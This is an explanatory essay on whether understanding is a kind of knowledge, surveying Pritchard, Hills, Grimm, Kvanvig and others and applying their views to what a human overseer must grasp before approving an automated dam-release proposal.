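# Understanding versus knowledge, and what a person must grasp to approve an action

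## Knowing, understanding and approving: the terms and a worked example

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Over the past thirty years or so, epistemologists have paid growing attention to a related state, understanding, and they disagree about whether it is a kind of knowledge. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because many important actions need one person's permission. A surgeon needs a patient's signature before operating, and some AI systems wait for a human's go-ahead before they act. Often the person who gives permission did not devise the plan and could not have. What must that person grasp for their "yes" to be more than going along?

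Assent is going along with a proposal. Approval is authorising an action, which means using one's own authority to permit it and taking on some responsibility for it. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp based their account of informed consent on much the same idea. The overseer is the person whose approval an action needs.

Philosophers also use "assent" in a different sense, to mean belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes believing that the sky is blue as assenting, or saying "Yes", to that statement. But an overseer can believe every word of a proposal and still turn it down, or go along with one whose premises she doubts. "Belief" is therefore the safer word for taking a statement to be true.

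### Four states of mind

Knowledge-that is knowing that a statement is true. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining. She can know this without knowing much else about the rain, such as what is causing it or when it will stop.

Knowledge-why is knowing that one thing is so because of another. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Michael Hannon gives the example of a person who knows that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions. She has knowledge-why whether she noticed the cause herself or a reliable friend told her.

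Understanding-why is grasping how one thing depends on another. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding* (2009) contrasts it with knowledge through an example. You see a woman in a coffee shop jolt her table with her knee and spill her coffee, and you understand why it spilled. You then describe this to someone who was not there. You are reliable and he believes you, so he knows that the coffee spilled because of the jolt. Grimm argues that he could know this without being able to say whether a harder jolt would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled without a jolt.

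Grimm claims only that people might be this helpless, not that they usually are. When they can answer such questions, he says, they have done some thinking beyond taking a witness's word. With coffee cups, this thinking is so easy that people don't notice doing it, because they have carried full cups across a room themselves, but few people are as familiar with a power grid or a dam.

Objectual understanding is understanding a whole subject or system. In Grimm's example, a man knows a great deal about the New York subway, including its history and routes, but his friends may still say that he doesn't really know it, meaning that he has no idea how the parts work together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives a similar example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. An overseer might need understanding-why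 for the particular action in front of her, objectual understanding of the system she is in charge of or the machine advising her, or both kinds of understanding.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding-why is anything more than knowledge-why. Hannon calls the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge "reductionism". Aristotle held this view, and it has been dominant in the philosophy of science. Jonathan Kvanvig, Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills are among those who reject it. Ordinary language provides some evidence against reductionism, since French distinguishes *savoir pourquoi* from *comprendre pourquoi*, and German, Russian and Hebrew have similar distinctions. Hannon calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems fair because all languages have many near-synonyms.

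The labels are rough. Hannon lists Grimm as a reductionist, yet Grimm argues that the absent friend may know the cause of the spill without understanding it. A philosopher can hold that understanding is knowledge and still deny that one true sentence is enough to provide it. That denial matters more than the label for an overseer, who often has little more than a sentence to go on.

### Dependence, grasping and truth

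In a dependence relation, a change in one thing makes a difference to another. Cause and effect is the most familiar kind. Michael Lynch's *Understanding and Coming to Understand* identifies three kinds in a single chess move. Pushing the bishop causes it to change position. It also leaves the bishop open to capture by a pawn, which is a matter of logic. And the move is possible only because the rules define a bishop as a piece that travels diagonally, so it depends on what "bishop" means. A driver who understands her car grasps a chain of such relations, in which the car will not move without the battery and the battery will not charge without the alternator.

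A correlation can mislead people about what causes what. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from 1886. Fever was more common where people took more quinine, so a careless reader of the figures might have concluded that quinine caused fever. In fact, people took quinine because they lived where fever was common. Both explanations fit the figures, but they differ on what would happen if someone took the quinine away, and an official deciding whether to ban it would need to get that right.

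Understanding seems to require a mental hold on how one thing depends on another, which is called grasping. Philosophers disagree about what grasping consists in, but many explain it as an ability to say what would change if something else did. Petri Ylikoski makes this ability central in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009). He holds that understanding consists of knowledge about relations of dependence, which people show by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, and explaining it to others. On his view, a person understands a thing better the more what-if questions she can answer correctly and the more varied those questions are.

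Lynch shows what such an ability is good for with an example that alludes to Plato. You ask three people the way to Larissa. One looks it up on a phone, and another remembers the route he took last year. The third can also explain how the terrain and the state of the surface make certain roads impassable, even though they look good on the map. All three give the right answer, and Lynch, who is tolerant about what counts as knowledge, says they all know the way. He reserves "understanding" for the third. The difference would matter if the usual road flooded, because the third person could rule out alternatives that only look good on the map.

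A state is factive if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, because nobody can know what is false. A man rescued from a forest may say that he "knew" he was going to die, but since he lived, he was only certain of it. Most philosophers treat understanding-why as factive too. Suppose a man who thinks he is psychic sees a stranger trip and believes that he caused the fall with his mind. The fall now makes perfect sense to him, but he does not understand why it happened. It is less clear whether understanding a whole subject is factive, because scientists get much of their understanding from simplifications that they know to be false.

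### How understanding returned to epistemology

The word "epistemology" comes from the Greek *episteme*, which translators long rendered as "knowledge". Since the late 1970s, several scholars of ancient philosophy have argued that "understanding" is closer. On this reading, Plato thought a person with *episteme* has a systematic view of a subject and not just a collection of truths, and Aristotle thought she must grasp a thing's cause. Later philosophers asked instead how anyone could be sure of single statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two possible reasons for the change, the rise of scepticism in the centuries after Aristotle and the European wars of religion, when it became urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones, even isolated ones.

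Three philosophers did most to revive interest in understanding. Catherine Elgin argued from the 1990s that the achievements of science and art make little sense as a pursuit of knowledge and much more as a pursuit of understanding. Linda Zagzebski came to the topic through the study of intellectual virtues, the excellences of a good mind, and thought it lopsided to examine only the virtues that lead to knowledge. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she held that we can understand structures that do not take the form of statements, such as a car, a piece of music or a person's character. Kvanvig argued in a 2003 book that understanding is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification, but that the same is not true of knowledge.

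Zagzebski's proposal bears most directly on approval. If she is right, a list of true statements about a dam, however long, might not by itself amount to understanding it, and a diagram could help an overseer more than another page of text.

### The feeling of understanding

Philosophers of science were slower to come round because they took understanding to be a feeling. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the field until the 1970s, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the circumstances. He thought it didn't matter whether the deduction gave anyone "a feeling of empathic familiarity", since a bad explanation can produce that feeling and a good one can fail to. Conspiracy theories, for example, give some people a strong sense that everything fits. J. D. Trout went further in 2002, arguing that understanding is irrelevant to the theory of explanation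 and possibly dangerous.

In *Making sense of understanding* (2004), Henk de Regt took up Trout's challenge. He accepted nearly everything Hempel had said about the feeling of understanding but denied that the feeling is the understanding. A person can have either without the other. On his view, understanding depends on skill, above all skill in using a theory. Michael Scriven had made a related point against Hempel in 1962, arguing that understanding can be tested objectively and that examinations routinely test it.

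*Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) sets out a range of opinions on the feeling of understanding, some of them favourable. Peter Lipton thought that the "aha" experience might guide scientists towards better explanations as well as motivate them. Grimm considered the feeling reliable provided that the person's background beliefs are accurate. This implies that an overseer should trust the feeling least when the subject is new to her.

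Experiments give a further reason for caution. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how everyday things such as zips and can openers work. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, reports that participants rated 48 items and then had to explain in writing, step by step, how four of them worked. They also answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. They rated themselves again along the way, and their ratings fell. People overrated themselves much less on facts, such as the names of capital cities, or on the plots of films. Ylikoski reports that many were shocked at their own ignorance. Among the causes Keil suggests are that people mistake what they could work out by looking at the object for what they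 already know, and that they seldom have to explain anything, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Even scientists can calculate an answer correctly and explain it wrongly. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable, but his explanation in words was wrong. As Shiffrin and colleagues recount, it would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the same problem.

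Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both the feeling of understanding and the ability to predict in the same people. They asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Each graph had a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined the AI's choice. For one group the highlighting was fully correct. For the others it overlapped with the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. After twenty practice rounds with feedback, everyone made twenty predictions without feedback. The group with correct highlighting got 69% right on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, the averages were 54% and 53%. Yet 40% and 37% of the people in those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct highlighting.

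The graphs were deliberately meaningless so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, whereas an engineer reading a river forecast can. Successful prediction is also an imperfect sign of understanding. Of the 23 people in the best group who got at least 16 of the 20 right, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Still, like many overseers, the participants could not check whether the explanation they were given was accurate, and a fair number felt that they understood anyway.

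### A reservoir and a forecast

An invented example illustrates the gap with numbers. The surface of a reservoir is 2.0 m below the crest of its dam and covers 20 square kilometres. A storm is forecast to bring in 700 cubic metres of water a second for 48 hours. If the water rises above the crest, it will flow over the dam, which can destroy it. An automated system proposes releasing 500 cubic metres a second throughout the storm, but it cannot open the gates until an overseer approves.

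The lake gains whatever flows in and does not flow out, and the gain spreads over its surface:

rise = (inflow − release) × time ÷ area

Forty-eight hours is 172,800 seconds, and 20 square kilometres is 20,000,000 square metres, so:

rise = (700 − 500) × 172,800 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.73 m

The water stops 27 cm short of the crest, and the dam holds. (The formula treats the lake as a box with vertical sides and the inflow as perfectly steady. Neither is true of a real reservoir, but the simplification does no harm here.)

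The formula also gives the inflow at which the plan fails. Filling the last 2.0 m takes 40,000,000 cubic metres of water, so to fill it in 172,800 seconds, inflow must exceed outflow by about 231 cubic metres a second. With 500 going out, the dam overtops once the inflow passes about 731, which is only 4.5% above the forecast of 700. The margin is thin because the lake's rise depends on the difference between inflow and outflow. The forecast difference is only 200, so an extra 31 increases it by about 16%.

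Other changes have effects that are just as easy to work out:

| Inflow (m³/s) | Release (m³/s) | Duration (hours) | Calculated rise (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 500 | 48 | 1.73 | Holds |
| 700 | 0 | 48 | 6.05 | Overtops after about 16 hours |
| 770 | 500 | 48 | 2.33 | Overtops after about 41 hours |
| 700 | 500 | 60 | 2.16 | Overtops after about 56 hours |
| 700 | 460 | 48 | 2.07 | Overtops after about 46 hours |
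| 770 | 600 | 48 | 1.47 | Holds |

Now suppose the overseer hears only, "Release 500 or the dam overtops." This is true if the alternative is keeping the gates shut, because the water would then pass the crest within a day. If the source is reliable and she believes it, she has knowledge-why. She knows that the gates should open because the dam would otherwise overtop, and she has a true reason for saying yes. But she couldn't work out the figure of 731 from that sentence, or that the plan fails if the storm lasts for 60 hours or if a gate sticks and lets out only 460. She may well feel that she understands, because everybody knows that water rises when it flows in faster than it drains.

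Somebody could also tell her about the 731. She would then know one more true fact, but it would be useful only until the storm ran into a third day. An overseer who grasps how the rise depends on inflow, release, time and area doesn't need to be told, because she can work out that figure and every row of the table herself. She also has a reason to ask how wrong the inflow forecasts have been in the past, and whether a release of 600 would be wiser, though it would send more water down on whoever lives below the dam. She might still approve 500 after hearing the answers.

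## The child who is told why the house burned down

An overseer who has heard only that the dam will overtop unless the gates open is in much the same position as a child in an example by Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why, and the owner, who understands what happened, tells him. Pritchard says the boy now knows why the house burned down, since he knows that faulty wiring was the cause. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down. In another version, a fire officer tells him the cause.

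If Pritchard is right on both counts, a person can have a true reason from a reliable source and still lack understanding-why. Reductionists, who hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, must either rebut the example or identify some further knowledge that the boy lacks.

It is hard to deny that the boy knows why the house burned down. Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, points out that it would be odd to say Maria doesn't know why her grandfather died when she knows that stomach cancer killed him. The gap between knowing why and understanding why also appears when people find the cause themselves. Lawler imagines a scientist who establishes by reliable techniques that oxygen was the decisive factor in a chemical reaction, but who can only guess how it had that effect. Like the boy, she can't explain how the cause worked.

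According to Pritchard, the boy needs a sound explanatory story about how the cause and the effect are related. Lawler makes this more precise with a question from the philosopher Bradford Skow: "What does that have to do with it?" The boy can't say what the wiring has to do with the fire. Suppose, by contrast, that a rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres a second because someone dropped it from one metre. A person who can say what the height has to do with the speed, perhaps by citing a law of gravitation, knows what connects the two.

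The example works only if the boy knows a moderate amount. Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends the view that understanding is just knowledge, and replies to Pritchard that if the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is, then for all he knows it might be a kind of lightning strike. In that case, he doesn't know that faulty wiring caused the fire, only that something grown-ups call "faulty wiring" did. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, similarly worries that the boy may be parroting the sentence.

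Lawler answers by adding detail to the story. The boy knows roughly what faulty wiring is and may have some guesses about how it starts fires, but he can't say how it started this one. That seems enough to save the example. It is also the version that matters for approval, because an overseer usually knows what a gate and a dam are.

### What the boy is missing

Alison Hills gives the most detailed account. Take a fact and the reason for it. Hills holds that a person who understands why the fact is so believes both and, in the right circumstances, has six abilities:

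1. She can follow an explanation that someone else gives her.
2. She can give an explanation in her own words.
3. From the reason, she can conclude that the fact is true, or probably true.
4. From a slightly different reason, she can draw the right conclusion about a similar case.
5. From the fact, she can supply the reason.
6. From a similar fact, she can supply the right reason for that one.

Hills calls this "cognitive control". A person who has it believes that the relation between the fact and the reason holds, and can also use that relation.

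The boy would pass the fifth test, since his father gave him the answer. He would probably fail the fourth and sixth, which concern cases nobody has told him about. The third fits the example badly because many houses have faulty wiring and never burn, so even a fire chief couldn't conclude from the wiring alone that there had probably been a fire. Hills's list works best when the reason makes the fact at least likely.

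*Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024) describes a student who reads in a reliable textbook that ammonia is polar because its molecule is shaped like a pyramid. A polar molecule has a slightly positive side and a slightly negative side. The student has good reason to trust the book, so she knows why ammonia is polar. If she also understood why, she would see that the molecule would not be polar if it were a flat triangle with the nitrogen atom in the middle and a hydrogen atom at each corner, because the pulls along the three bonds would cancel out. If she had only the textbook's sentence, she might not be able to work this out, or to infer that water is polar from the fact that its molecule is bent.

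Grimm uses arithmetic to explain grasping. Suppose you trust a calculator that adds 207 and 86 and gives 293. You now know the sum. A reliable friend then tells you that the answer is necessarily 293. You accept this too, but you still don't see for yourself that the sum couldn't have been anything else. Grimm thinks that seeing this takes a different mental ability from accepting a statement, and that you see a relation between the numbers themselves.

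Grimm thinks understanding a cause is similar, in that the person sees how a change in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in another. He counts this as knowledge of causes but denies that it is knowledge-that, which makes him an unusual reductionist. He also uses "cause" broadly enough to cover every dependence relation. For example, Saint Francis was good because he was benevolent, even though his benevolence didn't bring his goodness into existence.

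On this view, the boy has some understanding if he sees that the house would still be standing had the wires been sound, though the fire chief has much more. If he merely accepts what he hears, he doesn't understand. Grimm denies that the boy must also know how the faulty wiring started the fire. A cook understands why her eyes water when she chops onions, he argues, even if only a chemist could name the sulphur compounds responsible and predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. If the cook's ignorance of chemistry ruled out understanding, the chemist's ignorance of basic physics might rule it out too, and most of what people ordinarily call understanding would not count.

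This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation. It is weaker against Pritchard and Lawler, who ask only for some account, even a rudimentary one, of what connects the cause to the effect.

Daniel Wilkenfeld locates the ability in a person's mental picture of a thing. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2017) quotes his definition, under which a person who understands something must be able to manipulate a mental stand-in for it in a way that would let her manipulate the thing itself if nothing interfered. An electrician can imagine loosening a connection and work out what would happen to the current, but the boy can't do this because he has no mental picture of the circuit.

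Christoph Kelp has challenged accounts like this one with the case of an agent who knows everything about a subject but is completely passive. If she understands the subject, understanding can't consist in an ability to manipulate anything. Wilkenfeld might reply that her passivity only keeps her from using the ability, just as an electrician still understands circuits while asleep. But if the agent could never draw any inference under any conditions, it is hard to see how she differs from a long list of facts. Either way, the case matters little for an overseer, because a person who can't use what she knows can't weigh a proposal.

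### Would more knowledge be enough?

Sliwa holds the simplest reductionist view, that a person understands why something is so if and only if she knows why. On this view, the boy either both knows and understands why the house burned down, perhaps to a small degree, or does neither.

Understanding comes in degrees. *Is Understanding Reducible?* compares two people who know that faulty wiring burned a house down. One heard it from an extremely reliable witness. The other has experience as an electrician and worked it out by investigating the scene. They know the same cause, but the second person understands better. That difference is hard to explain if understanding why is exactly the same as knowing why.

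Sliwa and Kelp give a better answer in later work, where they explain a person's degree of understanding by all the relevant things she knows. The electrician understands more because she also knows how wires can be faulty and why houses are combustible. Kelp adds that the knowledge must be well connected, since a person might know a great deal and be unable to bring it together. This accounts for both the boy, who lacks the further knowledge, and the student who memorises a textbook but lacks the connections. But Kelp now uses "well connected" to explain much of what other philosophers explain by "grasping", and the phrase needs explaining just as much.

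*Is Understanding Reducible?* also offers a counterexample to this improved view. Annie, Brian and Carl start with the same beliefs. They know that methane harms the environment and that it is wrong to support industries that harm it, but none of them thinks that the meat industry does. Annie then sees a headline in the *New York Times* about the methane that the meat industry produces. Brian sees a similar headline on a conspiracy website that also has articles about fake Moon landings, and believes it. Carl sees neither headline. Brian doesn't know that the meat industry produces methane, because his source is too unreliable. Yet he can now give the same explanation as Annie of why eating meat is wrong (the example assumes that it is), while Carl can give none. A true belief that falls short of knowledge seems to have improved Brian's understanding.

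Carl, like Brian, knows that the meat industry does harm if it produces methane, so a reductionist can't explain Brian's improvement by that knowledge. In the paper's example, if scientists discovered tomorrow that domestic cats produce vast quantities of methane, nobody would say that we had understood all along why keeping cats is wrong.

The example is persuasive if understanding is compatible with Brian's kind of luck, which some philosophers deny. Even then, it refutes only the claim that every part of a person's understanding must be something she knows. Brian needed only one more true belief, not a special power of mind, to match Annie's understanding, and most reductionists could accept that.

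Other critics of Hills accept that understanding takes abilities but deny that these abilities are unusual. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding: Not Know-How* (2018) that they are the same ones people use to get ordinary knowledge-that. A detective who discovers that a client's wife is having an affair has to tell good sources from bad ones and draw the right conclusion from what they say. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test rival explanations. Xingming Hu makes a related point about what-if questions. Suppose a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu thinks she clearly doesn't even know that the push is the cause. If so, knowing a cause already involves some of what Hills and Grimm reserve for understanding.

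Morita replies that Sullivan and Hu confuse the abilities a person needs to gain knowledge with those she gains by understanding. In one of Sullivan's examples, old 9-volt batteries start a fire in a cardboard box. Sullivan suggests that anyone who knew this could also conclude that AA batteries would not have caused a fire. But a homeowner might know about the 9-volt batteries only because a fire marshal told him. To learn it that way, he needs to be able to recognise a trustworthy marshal, which he can do without knowing anything about batteries. He might not realise that AA batteries would not have caused a fire, or that tape across the terminals could have prevented this one. Morita seems right, since plenty of people can pick a good expert in a field where they couldn't answer a question themselves.

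In the toy car example, Morita agrees that the child must be able to say what would have happened without the push. But he thinks this takes only an understanding of the word "because", which she needs before she can know any cause at all. Answering harder questions requires understanding the explanation as well as knowing it. Suppose a student has learned that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the Earth's rotation. He can say what would happen if the Earth didn't rotate, but he may not be able to say whether the rotation also determines which way water swirls down a bathtub drain. A student who understood the explanation, Morita argues, would see that the effect is pronounced only on a very large scale.

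The bathtub is a demanding test, and Morita admits that it is hard to say exactly which questions a person must be able to answer. His reply also does not count against Sliwa's later view. She can say that the homeowner simply needs to know more about batteries, and the student more about the scale of the effect.

Lawler's own view is similar. Knowing why requires only the information that one thing depends on another, while understanding why also requires information about what connects them. Lawler calls knowledge-why "shallow" when it lacks information about the connection. The difference is in what the person has learned, so explaining it doesn't require a mysterious act of grasping, though Lawler leaves open whether understanding also requires special abilities.

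Lawler also doubts that people who know a cause must be good at answering what-if questions. Most people know that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 happened partly because a U.S. housing bubble burst, but the financial system is so complex that even experts may be unable to say how particular changes would have affected the crisis. In another example, Anne shoots Carl, and Bob would have shot him if she hadn't. Carl died because Anne shot him, even though he would have died anyway.

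That last example refutes the simple rule that an effect would not have happened without its cause. What-if questions can still test understanding, though, because a person who understood Carl's death would know about Bob and would answer that Carl would have died anyway.

### Can one person give another understanding?

Knowledge passes easily from one person to another. If you know that the next train leaves at 4:15 and you tell me, then usually I know it too. In his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm quotes Myles Burnyeat's claim that understanding doesn't normally pass between people in this way. A teacher may explain diabetes perfectly well, and the students may take notes but still not understand it.

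Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to do the work of understanding with her own mind. A good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it. Hills reaches a similar conclusion from her six abilities. People can't generally acquire a skill by hearing someone describe it, and if understanding is a kind of skill, it will be no easier to pass on.

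Pritchard adds that understanding is always an achievement, because it takes either overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability, whereas someone who learns a fact from a reliable speaker owes her success mainly to the speaker. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon object that some understanding is easy, since anyone can work out that a tumble-dryer has stopped because someone unplugged it. Lawler replies that a person must apply what she knows about sockets, cables and electricity to see how unplugging the dryer stops the drum, and that this seems effortless only because she learned it long ago.

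Lawler has a better example against Pritchard. A reliable speaker tells Tina that chopping onions releases an irritant gas, which stimulates tears. Tina can grasp this connection between the onions and the tears by following one fairly simple sentence. She gains a limited understanding of why her eyes water entirely by listening.

Boyd builds a general argument on examples like this. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes throws four bad balls on purpose, which lets the batter walk to first base. A spectator asks why, and a fan explains that this batter is very good and the next one is poor, so it is safer to let this one walk. If the spectator knows a lot about baseball but has never come across this tactic, she can fit the explanation into what she already understands, and she grasps it as soon as she has taken in the words. A complete newcomer might remember every word and still have to work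 out how the facts fit together.

How easy something is to understand therefore depends on the listener as well as the subject. A chess master may need only a brief description to understand a new defence that would take a beginner weeks. Boyd agrees with Zagzebski that nobody can grasp something for someone else, but nobody can believe something for someone else either, and people still gain knowledge by listening.

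In Grimm's own example, you ask a friend why he is late, he says "traffic", and you understand. Hu thinks the speaker passes on some understanding even in cases like the boy's, because knowing a cause already involves a low degree of understanding.

Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, argues that people depend on each other for understanding in the same ways as they do for knowledge. In one of her examples, Sherlock Holmes announces that a murdered woman had travelled to London from Cardiff, and Watson asks how he knows. Holmes explains that her coat is damp, though London has had no rain. Her umbrella is dry, so the wind must have been too strong for her to use it. The coat has not had time to dry, so she can't have travelled for more than two or three hours, and only Cardiff had rain and strong wind within that distance. Watson could not have worked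 this out alone, but once he has followed the argument, he has the reasons himself and no longer needs to rely on Holmes. Malfatti presents this as a case of knowledge and holds that understanding can come about in the same way.

She also says that a listener must connect new information to what they already believe. Suppose you learn from an excellent source that the Sephardic Jews left Spain in 1492. You believe it, but it puzzles you because you thought they had lived there peacefully for centuries. Then you read about earlier persecutions and the Alhambra Decree, which expelled them. Their departure now fits with your other beliefs. You can explain why it happened, and you might even suggest that many of them would eventually have left without the decree.

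The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Boyd accepts that with a difficult subject the teacher may only be able to lay the groundwork, which is roughly what Zagzebski says about all understanding. Her claim looks too strong for simple subjects such as onions and traffic. Pritchard's boy is not a counterexample to Boyd, because the boy lacks the background he would need to use what his father tells him.

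The same sentence may therefore give one overseer understanding and another only knowledge of a fact. Suppose both are told that the dam will overtop if the inflow passes 731 cubic metres a second, and that the forecast is 700. A hydrologist may see at once that the plan depends on the forecast being unusually accurate. Someone new to dams may notice only that 700 is less than 731 and feel reassured.

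### Six questions for the overseer

Hills's abilities are easy to turn into questions about the reservoir. One hypothetical overseer has heard only "Release 500 or the dam overtops" from a source she has good reason to trust. A second grasps how the rise in the lake depends on inflow, release, time and area. The fact to explain is that the gates should open, and the reason is that the dam would otherwise overtop.

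| Ability | Question | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | With the gates shut, 700 m³/s would fill the last 2.0 m in about 16 hours. Does that make sense? | Probably | Yes |
| 2. Explain in her own words | Why open the gates? | Rewords the sentence | Describes how fast the lake would fill |
| 3. Go from the reason to the fact | The dam will overtop unless the gates open. What should happen to the gates? | They should open | They should open |
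| 4. Draw a conclusion about a similar case | The forecast inflow rises to 770. Is a release of 500 still enough? | Can't tell | No, the dam would overtop after about 41 hours |
| 5. Go from the fact to the reason | The gates should open. Why? | The dam would overtop | The dam would overtop |
| 6. Explain a similar fact | For the next storm, the system proposes releasing 600. Why might that be? | Can only guess | Perhaps more inflow, a longer storm or a fuller lake |

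The first overseer passes the third and fifth tests as easily as the second overseer does, because the sentence she heard contains the answers. A lenient examiner would pass her on the first two as well. She fails the fourth and sixth, which concern something the sentence doesn't mention. An approval form that requires her to state the reason for the action would test only the fifth ability, and she could fill it in perfectly.

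She knows that more rain means a higher lake, so she might guess that a bigger storm calls for a bigger release. Grimm and Hu could fairly say that she understands a little. But she can't tell from the direction of a change alone whether the plan in front of her will fail.

Giving the first overseer one more figure, such as the 731, helps only while everything else stays as forecast. If the inflow were 750, the release 550 and the storm 50 hours long, she would again be unable to say whether the dam would hold. The second overseer can work out that the lake would rise by 1.8 m and the dam would hold. An engineer could give the first overseer a thick book of such results, and she could use it to answer any case it covered. But she would have no answer if the lake started half a metre higher than the book assumed.

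Knowing the formula for the lake's rise would help her far more than the whole book. The formula is a true statement that the engineer could tell her, and if she can use it, she will pass all six tests. That is good evidence for the reductionists, because she failed because she didn't know something, and learning it would fix the failure.

However, it is important that she can use it. Grimm mentions a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the earlier ones are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, and so on without end. Similarly, an overseer might recite the formula correctly but, when a gate sticks, not realise that the release is the number that has changed. Another sentence might help her,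 but she would have to apply that one too.

She might also do the sums correctly without understanding much about them. Real reservoirs have sloping banks, so the water spreads over a greater area as the lake fills, and the true rise is smaller than the calculated one. A person who understands how the rise depends on the area can say so without a calculator. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks similarly hold that a person understands a theory if they can recognise what follows from it in general terms without doing exact calculations.

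An overseer who doesn't understand an action thus usually needs more knowledge, and asking her a new question shows whether it has helped. A reductionist and Hills would both use this test, though the reductionist may say that an overseer who can answer has well-connected knowledge, and Hills may say that she has cognitive control.

Even the second overseer's understanding has limits. Suppose that after 48 hours the lake has risen by 2.07 m instead of the expected 1.73 m, and water is coming over the crest. A gate may have stuck, so that only 460 cubic metres a second were released, or the inflow may have been 740. Either would make inflow exceed release by 240, so she can't tell which happened from the water level alone, but she knows to check the gates and the river gauge. The first overseer knows only that she released 500, as the system proposed, and that the dam overtopped anyway.

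## Understanding reached by luck

The boy who hears about the faulty wiring seems to have knowledge without understanding. Kvanvig argued in his 2003 book that a person can also have understanding without knowledge. If he is right, understanding can't be a kind of knowledge.

His example is a reader who can answer any question about why the Comanche, a Native American people, dominated the southern plains of North America. She remembers what she read in a history book and sees how the facts in it explain one another. But most books on the subject are wrong, and she had no reason to prefer the accurate one she read. If she had picked a different book, almost everything she believes about the Comanche would be false.

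Kvanvig says the reader doesn't know this history, because knowledge requires a non-accidental link between mind and world, but he thinks she understands it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, quotes his reason: once her beliefs are true, understanding depends on "the internal seeing or appreciating of explanatory relationships", and where the beliefs came from is irrelevant. In a 2009 version of the case, the history book is full of errors, but the reader is dyslexic and happens to misread every false sentence as a true one. Kvanvig holds that even she could come to understand the subject.

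Pritchard's version is less far-fetched. Nero, as Khalifa (2013) calls him in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, comes home to find his house in flames. He asks a firefighter what caused the fire, and she correctly tells him that it was a faulty breaker box. Nero doesn't realise that many of the "firefighters" around him are on their way to a costume party. He could easily have asked one of them and believed a false answer. Pritchard thinks that Nero understands why his house caught fire but doesn't know why.

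### A dog behind the sheep, a barn among façades

Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have accepted that a belief can be true and well supported but too lucky to count as knowledge. If you look at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, you have a true belief about the time, but you don't know what time it is.

Pritchard distinguishes two ways a belief can be true by luck. In intervening luck, also called Gettier luck, something comes between the fact and the belief, and the belief is true only by coincidence. For example, a shepherd mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the pasture, which is true only because a real sheep is hidden behind the dog. In environmental luck, nothing comes between the fact and the belief, but the person's surroundings could easily have misled her. For example, a driver sees a real barn in a county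 where most of the apparent barns are only painted fronts. If she had looked at one of those instead, it would have fooled her.

The dyslexic reader's luck is intervening. Her book is not a reliable guide to the Comanche, and her misreadings have no connection with history, so they match it only by chance. Nero's luck is environmental. He has found a real firefighter, who would have given him a different answer if the cause of the fire had been different.

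### Does understanding survive?

Kvanvig thinks understanding is compatible with both kinds of luck. Pritchard thinks it is compatible only with environmental luck, because a person must get her understanding from a reliable source or method. Grimm, Khalifa and Kelp deny that either kind of luck separates understanding from knowledge. Grimm's encyclopedia article groups Hills with Pritchard, but Hannon reports that she accepts both kinds of lucky understanding, and Baumberger reports the same in *Types of understanding* (2011).

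Baumberger sides with Kvanvig. He imagines a book on global warming whose author made inspired guesses that all turned out correct. A reader could explain how warming depends on greenhouse gases and give reasons for the explanation. These are abilities, and Baumberger argues that a person who gains an ability by luck still has it. A man who learned to swim only because he fell off a boat can still swim. This comparison is open to dispute, though, because in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) report experiments in which luck seemed to undermine know-how as well.

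Grimm has a good reply to the idea that readers can gain understanding from a source that is right only by luck. He imagines lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of an accurate book about the Comanche. A reader would understand the logic of the story, and perhaps how things might go for some possible tribe. Grimm denies that she would understand the actual Comanche, because nothing connects the book to them. He makes the same point about an author who draws conclusions from a single case and happens to be right. The author doesn't understand why the Comanche prevailed, so it is hard to see how his readers could learn it from him.

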